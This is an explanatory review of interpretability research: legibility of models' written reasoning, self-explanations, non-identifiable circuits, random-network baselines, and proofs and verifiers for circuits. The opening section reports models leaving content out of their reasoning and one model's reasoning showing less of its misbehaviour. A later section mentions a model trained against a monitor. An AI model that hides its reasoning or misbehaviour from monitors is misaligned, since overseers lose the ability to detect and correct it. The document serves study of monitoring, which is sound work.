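A model that could control its written reasoning could leave things out of it. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about what their reasoning should contain. Larger models did somewhat better, but models did worse with more post-training and longer reasoning.

Later evidence is less reassuring. OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control of this kind, but nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet. AISI also found, as 凤凰网科技 reports, that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands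 of words. The models in AISI's test were following explicit instructions, and the institute gives no figures for how often they leave content out unprompted.

There are signs of a decline without such instructions too. In its system card for Astra, quoted in the post *astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

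### Predicting a model's other answers

The argument for written explanations is that they are still useful. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease in one patient and explains why. If the explanation correctly describes how the model decides, reading it should help someone predict the model's diagnosis for a similar patient.

Mayne and colleagues turned this idea into a large experiment. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair usually differed in one or two features, such as the patient's age. Each of 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, answered the first case and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that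 the explanation delivered:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If predictors were right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the score would be one third. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction with explanations, and a negative score would mean that the explanations made predictions less accurate.

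Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5% and accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The conclusions were the same when the chain of thought replaced the explanation written for the user. The models' own explanations also helped more than those written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. However, a model might be drawing on knowledge of its general tendencies rather than observing the computation behind the answer.

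The explanations misled predictors in a minority of cases. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the second case wrong after reading it. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it made the car swerve into the men. Each model answered each question only once, so chance could explain some reversals, but Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same pair.

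In the wider results, the models seem mostly to have had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts. In the income task, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to be highly misleading when the two people differed in education, and about 1.25 times as likely when they differed in occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the models were hiding their biases.

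Explanations help people as well as models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), participants saw a "robot's" answer to a yes/no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up. Their predictions were more accurate after they read the robot's explanation. The robot was GPT-4, so the result may not carry over to current models.

Hong and Roth also compared reasoning written before the answer with justifications written afterwards, using two language models as judges and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 as the models to predict:

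| Judge | Gain from a chain of thought | Gain from a later justification |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 30.2 points | 31.5 points |
| Stronger | 14.9 points | 15.6 points |

The justifications could not have helped produce the answers, because the models wrote them after answering. Yet they were at least as useful for prediction, so a good score on this kind of test doesn't show that the text had any part in the answer. Part of the measured gain may also have come from judges being more willing to guess once they had an explanation, since they were allowed to decline to predict.

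An explanation can predict a model's answers perfectly and still be wrong about how the model reached them. Haiku's description of carrying the 1 is a correct method of addition, so a reader could use it to predict Haiku's answer whenever Haiku adds correctly.

### Making the reasoning more informative

A model's written reasoning can help catch misbehaviour even if it is incomplete. An admission in the reasoning is useful evidence, though the lack of one doesn't prove that the model behaved well. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to a model's reasoning did better than those with access only to its actions, and that longer reasoning was typically more revealing.

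Developers may also be able to repair some of the damage that training does to written reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) add a final stage of training that rewards reasoning that has high mutual information with the model's output, meaning that knowing the reasoning makes the output much easier to predict. They tested this stage on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, including one trained against a monitor, and all three improved. In models with undamaged reasoning, the added training made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer and helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

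The reward has much the same weakness as NLA training. Reasoning can carry a lot of information about an answer without truthfully describing how the model arrived at it, and a false justification that always accompanies the same answer would score well.

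## Can different explanations of the same answer pass the same tests?

Two contradictory explanations built from a model's internals can pass the same tests, a weakness they share with written reasoning. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out every incompatible alternative. In very small networks, researchers can list and check every candidate explanation, so they can see how often explanations are not identifiable.

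### Six parts and sixteen perfect circuits

Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each of which is 0 or 1. The operation XOR, written $\oplus$, gives 1 if two values differ and 0 if they match. The network has six parts:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

Its output is the XOR of all six. Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and the output always equals $x_2$.

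To find a circuit, a researcher keeps some parts and lets the others contribute 0. Part $v_1$ alone gives the right output on every input. So do $v_2$ and $v_4$ together, because $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$. These two circuits share no parts and work differently, since one copies $x_2$ and the other recovers it from $x_1 \oplus x_2$. Of the 64 possible subsets, 16 reproduce the network's output on all four inputs. Matching the output is an especially weak test for an explanation of a single answer, because 32 subsets give the right output on one input such as $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$.

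### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers usually prefer smaller circuits, which are easier to understand. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four versions of this preference. In each, the circuit must match the network's output and also meet a further condition:

| Notion | Further condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its parts breaks the match | $v_1$ to $v_6$ |
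| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks the match | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks the match | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No matching circuit has fewer parts | $v_1$ |

The whole network is quasi-minimal because removing $v_1$ breaks the match, even though $v_6$ does nothing. The circuit $v_1, v_2, v_3$ passes the local test even though $v_2$ and $v_3$ can be removed together, since $v_1$ works alone. Subset-minimality rules out such unnecessary parts, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest circuit.

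Only the strictest notion picks out a single circuit here, and that circuit leaves out much of what the full network relies on. Flipping any one of the values $v_1$ through $v_5$ while the network runs also flips the output. If $v_1$ were the whole mechanism, changing $v_2$ would not affect the output.

We can say that $v_1$ supplies the answer and the other parts cancel out, but it is equally true that $v_2$ and $v_4$ supply it while $v_1$, $v_3$ and $v_5$ cancel out, because $x_2 \oplus x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = 0$. The smallest circuit is the shortest way to get the output from the available parts, but the network may not compute it that way.

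Many circuit-discovery methods try removing one part at a time. In this example, such a search would discard $v_6$ and then stop, because removing any of the other five parts changes the output. The resulting five-part circuit is far from the smallest, but it correctly predicts what happens when a researcher replaces a part's value with its value from another input. A more thorough search would find a smaller circuit that describes the mechanism less accurately.

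### Every explanation of a small network

Hadad and colleagues designed their example to make a point, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in trained networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for an exhaustive search. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of two inputs. They searched for explanations in two ways:

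- Starting from circuits, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. For each neuron in a perfect circuit, they then listed the logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations.
- Starting from algorithms, they took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates. They then searched for groups of neurons that could stand for the intermediate gates, requiring an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

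The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in all. The second found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations are incompatible because they attribute the same behaviour to different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit figures are underestimates because Méloux and colleagues skipped the largest circuits to keep the search manageable.

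These networks are far simpler than a language model. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, which suggests that the problem might be less severe in models that do many things. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that large models may behave differently, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

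They also consider whether the problem matters. If several explanations help people predict and control a model, a user may not need to know which is right. This is reasonable as long as the explanations agree about whatever the user plans to do. But a developer who wants to correct a wrong answer by editing the part of the model that caused it needs to know which part that was.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

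In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions shown. The researchers tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem with deeper causes. It collects cases in which standard methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. For example, sparse autoencoders have found apparently interpretable features in such networks, and circuit searches have found circuits.

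The most direct safeguard is to run the same method on random copies of the network. Let $T$ be the score of the explanation for the real model and $T_b$ the score that the method achieves on random copy $b$, out of $B$ copies. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just under the usual 5% threshold.

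Comparing a model with randomly reset copies of itself can change what a result means. In one experiment, a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) predicted whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model. The probe did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did it do significantly better than it did on 100 randomly reset copies of BERT. A random network still passes on information about which words a review contains, and those words are strong clues to whether it is positive. The probe's success therefore didn't show that BERT had computed the sentiment.

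Some findings survive a comparison with random layers. Another probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. It explained about 45% of the variance from the token vectors alone, before any layer had run, and about 38% after those vectors had passed through random layers. The trained model's last layers gave clearly better predictions than the random ones, so the model had learned something about geography that wasn't in the token vectors.

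### Treating an explanation as an estimate

Beating a random network shows that an explanation depends on what the model learned. It doesn't show that the explanation is the only one that fits. *The Dead Salmons* therefore proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher first fixes three things: a distribution $\mu$ of questions about the model, a set of allowed explanations, and a measure $d$ of error. The expected error of explanation $e$ is

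$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[\, d\big(q(M),\, S_e(q)\big) \,\big]$$

Here $q(M)$ is the true answer to question $q$ about model $M$, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer the explanation gives. A question might be what the model would output if one attention head's value were replaced with its value from another sentence. The explanation is identifiable if it alone has the lowest expected error. If several explanations tie, the researcher should report all of them, along with the uncertainty in the estimate.

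*The Dead Salmons* describes a network with two parts, A and B, which both copy the input $X$. The output is 1 if either part is 1. If an explanation only has to predict the network's output, "A alone", "B alone" and "both" are all perfect explanations. Preferring the smallest explanation rules out "both" but leaves A and B tied. Since A and B are interchangeable, no rule that treats them alike can choose between them.

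Researchers can tell these explanations apart by intervening on the network. If they set A to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input. "B alone" wrongly implies that changing A makes no difference, and "A alone" gives the wrong prediction when they set B to 1. Only "both" gives the correct prediction in every case.

Adding tests can shrink the set of explanations that pass them all, but never enlarge it. In a large model, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the explanations. In GPT-2 small, for example, experiments that left the name mover heads active would have missed most of what the backup heads can do.

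The framework also doesn't prevent a researcher from choosing a list of allowed explanations that guarantees their preferred one will be selected. The researcher is expected to publish the list so that readers can treat it as an assumption.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

The result of an interchange intervention depends on how the researcher maps the algorithm's variables to the model's activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any mapping is allowed, a network can pass the test for almost any algorithm that solves the same task.

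They study swaps in new coordinates, which an invertible function $\phi$ defines:

$$\tilde{x} = \phi^{-1}\big(\,[\phi(x_s)]_P,\; [\phi(x_b)]_{\text{rest}}\,\big)$$

Here $x_b$ is the activation on the sentence being completed, $x_s$ is the activation on the sentence that supplies the swapped value, and $P$ marks the coordinates assigned to the algorithm's variable. Researchers train $\phi$ so that the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. If $\phi$ can be as complicated as necessary, it can do the algorithm's work by itself, roughly as follows:

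1. Every input produces a different activation, so $\phi$ can in effect look up which input it was.
2. It puts the value of the algorithm's variable in the $P$ coordinates and everything else in the rest.
3. After a swap, the coordinates together determine what the algorithm would now output.
4. $\phi^{-1}$ converts them to an activation from which the later layers produce that output.

The last step requires the later layers to be able to produce every possible output. The theorem also assumes that the network solves the task, because without a swap $\phi^{-1}$ returns the original activation and the network gives its usual output. The remaining assumptions are that the inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Sutter and colleagues consider all these assumptions reasonable in practice, though some can fail.

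Their experiments used the Mary and John task and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible neural network as $\phi$, the interchange intervention accuracy was 100% even for language models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a linear $\phi$, accuracy on a model with 410 million parameters roughly followed the model's progress in learning the task and approached 100% only at the end of training.

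Another experiment trained $\phi$ on one set of names and tested it on another, and accuracy was low. The flexible mapping had learned something about particular names instead of a general variable for their order.

### What justifies restricting the mapping?

The obvious reply is that researchers should restrict which mappings they allow. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) builds this restriction into its definition of implementation, so that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a stated class of mappings. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised the underlying problem before modern AI, arguing that almost any physical object can count as running almost any program if the mapping is loose enough.

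Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations of the activation space, partly because later parts of a network can easily read information stored along a direction. Some experimental evidence also supports this restriction. In a small network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, researchers could not match the expected algorithm to sets of neurons, but a rotation was enough to reveal it. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stored such a variable non-linearly.

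Some small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences stored each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as the length of the vector. If a language model did something similar, a linear test could miss a real mechanism. Sutter and colleagues therefore recommend linear maps only to researchers who have reason to think the concept is stored linearly, and they admit that they can't formally justify their own leaning towards such maps.

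Geiger and colleagues think these questions are best approached through generalisation and prediction. On that view, we have reason to trust a mapping when it works on inputs that differ from those used to find it. The flexible mappings failed with new names, but the same kind of mapping had done very well on new sentences with familiar names, so how different the new inputs must be is a matter of judgement.

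Requiring a linear map doesn't rule out every false match. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps link causally unrelated features and so imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, the subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone failed to find meaningful representations on tasks that needed a more flexible map, but extra flexibility made such false links more likely. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even when two models agree under every corresponding intervention, this agreement may not show where each variable is represented.

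In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models share an algorithm without having to name it. Their method makes variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, then checks whether activations differ more between the two models than between variants of the same model. On the Mary and John task, GPT-2 and Pythia models had an average similarity score of 0.13 across families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This was expected because other researchers had found different circuits in the two families. If the method holds up, people could study a small model in place of a large one that works the same way. But the method needs a circuit to begin with, so any uncertainty about which circuit is right also applies to its results.

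### Does a circuit hold for the next question?

Even if a circuit correctly explains one answer, a user will want to know whether it also explains the answer to a similar question. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, the Mary and John task and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much each part of the model mattered and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, contains every part that appears in at least half of the examples' circuits. They then measured how much of each example's circuit the task's circuit covers:

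$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

They did this once with whole attention heads and MLPs as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons. They also compared two methods of estimating importance, EAP-IG and RelP, which both approximate the effect of patching each part without running the model separately for each one.

| | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
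| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Overlap between the two methods' circuits for the same task | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs carry over well from one example to the next, but they are not very specific to their task. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits with EAP-IG, and by 5.4 points more with RelP. These circuits consist largely of the same MLPs, whatever the task. With neuron circuits, removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another task's, but few of the neurons recurred from one example to the next. An explanation of a single answer therefore lists either heads and MLPs that would fit most other answers too, or neurons that would largely change with the next question.

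The last row of the table is the most worrying because the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Overlap here means the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. With heads and MLPs as parts, circuits from the two methods for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

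### One circuit, several mechanisms

A circuit that works well across many prompts may also combine several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrated this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing addition with a task that asked which object was in a box, after a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C". They found circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using each task alone and then an equal mixture of both. A faithfulness score of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than having no circuit.

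| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scores at least as well as the specialised ones on both tasks. But 98% of its connections appear in at least one of the specialised circuits, so it is mostly a combination of the two. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could easily mistake it for a single mechanism.

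The same can happen within what people regard as one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, difficulty or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

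Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before looking for a circuit. Their method scores the importance of each connection on each prompt, groups prompts with similar scores, and finds one circuit per group. This could help explain a single answer, because the circuit would come from prompts that the model seems to handle in the same way. However, the groups depend on importance scores, and Li and Subramani found that the scores from their two methods correlated only weakly (0.36 on average). Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ.

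### What replaces the removed parts

All these scores also depend on what a researcher substitutes for the parts outside the circuit. Common choices are zero, the part's average value, and its value on another prompt. In the six-part network, removed parts contributed 0. If they contributed 1 instead, the smallest circuit, $v_1$ alone, would give the wrong output on every input, while $v_2$ and $v_4$ would still give the right one. The smallest circuit would then no longer be faithful, even though the network hadn't changed.

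Hadad and colleagues measured this effect in image-recognition networks. They found circuits by replacing the values of the removed parts with zeros or averages, then checked whether each circuit would still match the network for every combination of values those parts could take over a continuous range of inputs.

| Images | Circuits that still matched, found with zeros | Circuits that still matched, found with averages |
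|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.4% | 33.3% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 38.0% | 40.5% |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 57.1% | 63.3% |

A much slower search, which proves the match for the whole range, found circuits of similar size, so the usual searches had often missed suitable ones.

Broader comparisons can be less sensitive to what replaces the removed parts. Li and Subramani used zeros in their main experiments, and their conclusions still held when they used averages. For a single answer, the choice partly determines what the circuit explains. Wang and colleagues used averages that kept information about the sentence's grammar, so their circuit explains only how GPT-2 picks the right name. Zeros would remove that information too, so the circuit would also have to explain why the model produces a name at all.

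## What has been proved about explanations, and for which models?

A circuit that works when a researcher sets the removed parts to zero may fail when those parts take other values, and testing a few values can't rule this out. A proof can cover all the values at once. Researchers have so far proved three kinds of statement: that a model is correct at least a certain share of the time, that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's output, and that a sparse autoencoder or transcoder stays close to what it imitates. The first two kinds of proof cover only very small networks, while the third covers language models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, but only one layer at a time.

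### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and each began training from a different random starting point. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

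The team then worked out how one of the models does this and checked that the others work the same way. At the last position, the head gives more weight to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's weight by about 3.4, so on the input "12, 60, 7, 31" almost all the attention goes to 60. The head then copies the number it attends to into the prediction, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

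One can prove how accurate such a model is without understanding it, by running it on all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) inputs and counting the correct answers. This takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations, or 140 trillion. A compact proof uses an explanation of the model to get a guarantee with much less work. Gross and colleagues wrote programs that read a model's weights and output a number, and they proved that for every model $M$ of this type

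$$C(M) \;\le\; \Pr_{t}\big[\, M(t) = \max(t) \,\big]$$

Here $C(M)$ is the program's output and $t$ is an input chosen uniformly at random. The output is therefore always a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The full proof consists of this general argument and a record of the program's run. The record makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so the team measured length by the number of operations the program performs.

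A wrong explanation can't lead to a false bound, because the program gives each unexplained part of the model whatever value would reduce accuracy the most. By contrast, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads outside their circuit with averages, which shows only what happens in a typical case. With worst-case values, a poor explanation produces a bound that is true but useless, such as "at least 0% accurate".

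### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

The first shortcut reduces the number of inputs to check. Gross and colleagues proved that the model must be right on a sequence if it is right on a set of simpler ones. Each simpler sequence contains the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other number from the original. For "12, 60, 7, 31", these include "12, 60, 12, 31" and "7, 60, 7, 31". The program then has to check combinations of three numbers instead of four, and it can reuse many intermediate results. The proof becomes about four million times shorter and still guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%.

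To shorten the proof further, the program has to avoid going through every combination of three numbers, so it finds the worst case for different parts of the model separately and adds the results. The sum can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part adds 10 to a score when the last number is odd, another subtracts 10 when it is odd, and neither changes the score when it is even. The total is always 0, but adding the two worst cases gives −10. Someone who knows that the second part depends mainly on the last number can move its average for each last number into the first part before looking for the worst case. This gives the exact answer in the example, and in the real models it doubled the guaranteed accuracy without noticeably lengthening the proof.

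| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average over 151 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Avoid those combinations, using the averaging step | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Avoid those combinations, without the averaging step | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

More faithful explanations also gave tighter bounds. Some of the proofs assume that the head's attention depends only on the size of each number. This is nearly true of all the models, and the bounds tended to be higher for the models where it was closer to true. Small inaccuracies can still make a bound trivial. This happened when the team simplified each of the matrices that determine attention. The real error was small, but the worst possible combination of the separate errors was orders of magnitude larger.

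A proof's length and tightness together make it informative about an explanation. Running the model on every input is a long proof that gives a perfect bound without any understanding, while an empty proof is enough to show that accuracy is at least 0%. A proof that is both short and tight usually requires an explanation that captures most of what the model does. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of explanations found by any other method.

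These proofs concern overall performance, so they don't explain a single answer. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy, for example, doesn't show why a model answered 60 to "12, 60, 7, 31". Running the model once is enough to prove that it outputs 60 on that input, so that proof requires no explanation.

### Exposing an incomplete explanation

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used the method to judge between competing explanations. They studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of objects. The network receives two permutations and has to name the single permutation that has the same effect as carrying out one after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

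Two earlier teams had explained such networks in different ways. Wu and colleagues proposed a new explanation that accounts for what both had observed, and wrote a program to test it:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of permutations, find the margin by which the idealised network prefers the correct answer to any other.
3. Calculate how much of that margin the real network could lose by differing from the idealised one.
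4. If the margin is larger than the possible loss, count the pair as correct.

The share of pairs that the program counts is a lower bound on the real network's accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The bound was at least 95% for 45 of them, but the program guaranteed nothing for about half. The researchers found that many of the networks without a guarantee departed from the explanation, for example by lacking some of the neurons it requires. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input.

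The program Wu and colleagues wrote for one of the earlier explanations gave a bound of 0% for every network. The original evidence for that explanation came from interventions. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that the explanation could not describe, the results again favored the explanation. The interventions were therefore weak evidence for it, and the attempt to write a proof revealed what the explanation was missing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed proof is also weak evidence against an explanation, because the program may rely on needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

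### How a verifier covers infinitely many inputs

In both projects, the researchers designed proofs for one type of network with a finite list of inputs. The brightness of a pixel or an entry in the residual stream can vary continuously, so nobody can list all the possibilities. Neural-network verifiers are general-purpose programs for such cases. The user supplies a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of forbidden outputs $S$. The verifier then tries to prove that

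$$\text{for every } x \in X: \quad f(x) \notin S$$

Many verifiers pass a whole set of points through the network at once. One convenient type of set, which Ladner and Althoff use, is the zonotope:

$$Z = \Big\{\, c + \sum_i \beta_i\, g_i \;:\; -1 \le \beta_i \le 1 \,\Big\}$$

Here $c$ is the centre of the set, and each vector $g_i$ is a direction in which the set extends. The verifier can pass a zonotope through a linear layer exactly by transforming only $c$ and the vectors $g_i$.

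Nonlinear steps require an approximation. Suppose the input $x$ to a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, lies somewhere between −1 and 1. The output then always lies between $0.5x$ and $0.5x + 0.5$, so the verifier can write

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25\,\beta, \qquad -1 \le \beta \le 1$$

This keeps the calculation simple but includes outputs that the ReLU can't produce. The formula allows values down to −0.5, though a ReLU's output is never negative. This excess can grow with every layer.

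If the enlarged output set contains no forbidden output, the proof is complete, because every real output lies inside that set. If it contains a forbidden output, the network might still never produce it, so the verifier can split the problem into smaller cases. For example, if it treats $x$ below 0 and $x$ above 0 separately, the ReLU is exactly linear in each case. The verifier keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a real counterexample, or runs out of time.

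### Circuits that match on every nearby image

Hadad and colleagues used a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, to find circuits in image-recognition networks. They call a circuit $C$ input-robust if it matches the full network $G$ throughout a continuous set of inputs:

$$\text{for every } z \in \mathcal{Z}: \quad \big|\, f_C(z) - f_G(z) \,\big| \le \delta$$

In the experiments, $\mathcal{Z}$ usually contains three chosen images and every version of them in which no input value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The functions $f_C$ and $f_G$ give the score for the correct class, with the parts outside the circuit set to zero.

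A verifier accepts one network, but this statement compares two, so Hadad and colleagues feed the same input to the full network and a copy of the circuit, and treat the pair as one network with two outputs. The forbidden outputs are pairs of scores that differ by more than $\delta$. Checking each network separately would be much less precise. If both scores range from 0 to 10, the separate ranges allow a difference of 10, even if the scores always rise and fall together.

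To find a circuit, the researchers start with the whole network and try removing one part at a time. They accept a removal only if the verifier proves that the circuit still matches. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked the match only on the three original images, then used the verifier to check whether the resulting circuits matched on all of $\mathcal{Z}$.

| Images | Parts in the network | Parts in circuits found by sampling | Share of those circuits that match on all of $\mathcal{Z}$ | Parts in proved circuits |
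|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |

Most of the sampled circuits fail on some nearly identical image. The proved circuits match the model on every such image by construction, and on average have only 0.7 to 3.3 more parts. The percentages exclude the few circuits that the verifier could not decide in time.

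The guarantee's usefulness depends on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. When Hadad and colleagues increased $\varepsilon$ on the digits from 0.005 to 0.05, the proved circuits grew from an average of 14.5 neurons to 28.8 of the network's 34. A circuit that large is hardly simpler than the network. The tolerance $\delta$ was also large, at 2 for the digits and everyday objects. Raising one class's score by 2 while the others stay the same multiplies its odds by about 7.4. The condition doesn't restrict the other classes' scores, so the circuit could pick a different class than the network does.

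Hadad and colleagues also tested a condition closer to what a user would care about, which required the correct class to stay ahead of the next-highest class by at least half the original margin. On the digits, 73% of the sampled circuits met this condition throughout $\mathcal{Z}$. The proved circuits averaged 12.0 neurons, compared with 5.2 for the sampled ones.

### Covering every replacement value

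Input robustness fixes the removed parts at zero, so it doesn't settle whether the circuit depends on that choice. Hadad and colleagues call a circuit patching-robust if it still matches when the removed parts take any values they could have on nearby inputs:

$$\text{for every } z \in \mathcal{Z}: \quad \big|\, f_C\big(x \mid \bar{C} = h(z)\big) - f_G(x) \,\big| \le \delta$$

Here $x$ is the image whose classification the circuit should explain, $\bar{C}$ is the set of removed parts, and $h(z)$ gives their values when the full network runs on $z$. The encoding again has two halves, but they now receive different inputs. The circuit receives the fixed image $x$, while a full copy of the network receives $z$, which varies. The encoding copies the values $h(z)$ from the full network into the gaps in the circuit.

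Many of the circuits found with zeros or averages failed this test, and the failure rate rose steeply as $\mathcal{Z}$ grew. Among digit circuits found with zeros, 87% passed at $\varepsilon = 0.005$, but only about 1% passed at $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

A patching-robust circuit comes with a guarantee that covers a whole set of interventions, which comparing outputs on ordinary inputs can't provide. But these interventions change only the parts outside the circuit, so they don't test whether the parts inside do what a researcher thinks they do.

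The two guarantees can also hold together. Hadad and colleagues certified this for circuits on 50 images of digits, using a three-branch encoding. Under certain conditions, adding parts to a circuit that has both guarantees preserves the match, and a simple search then finds a subset-minimal circuit.

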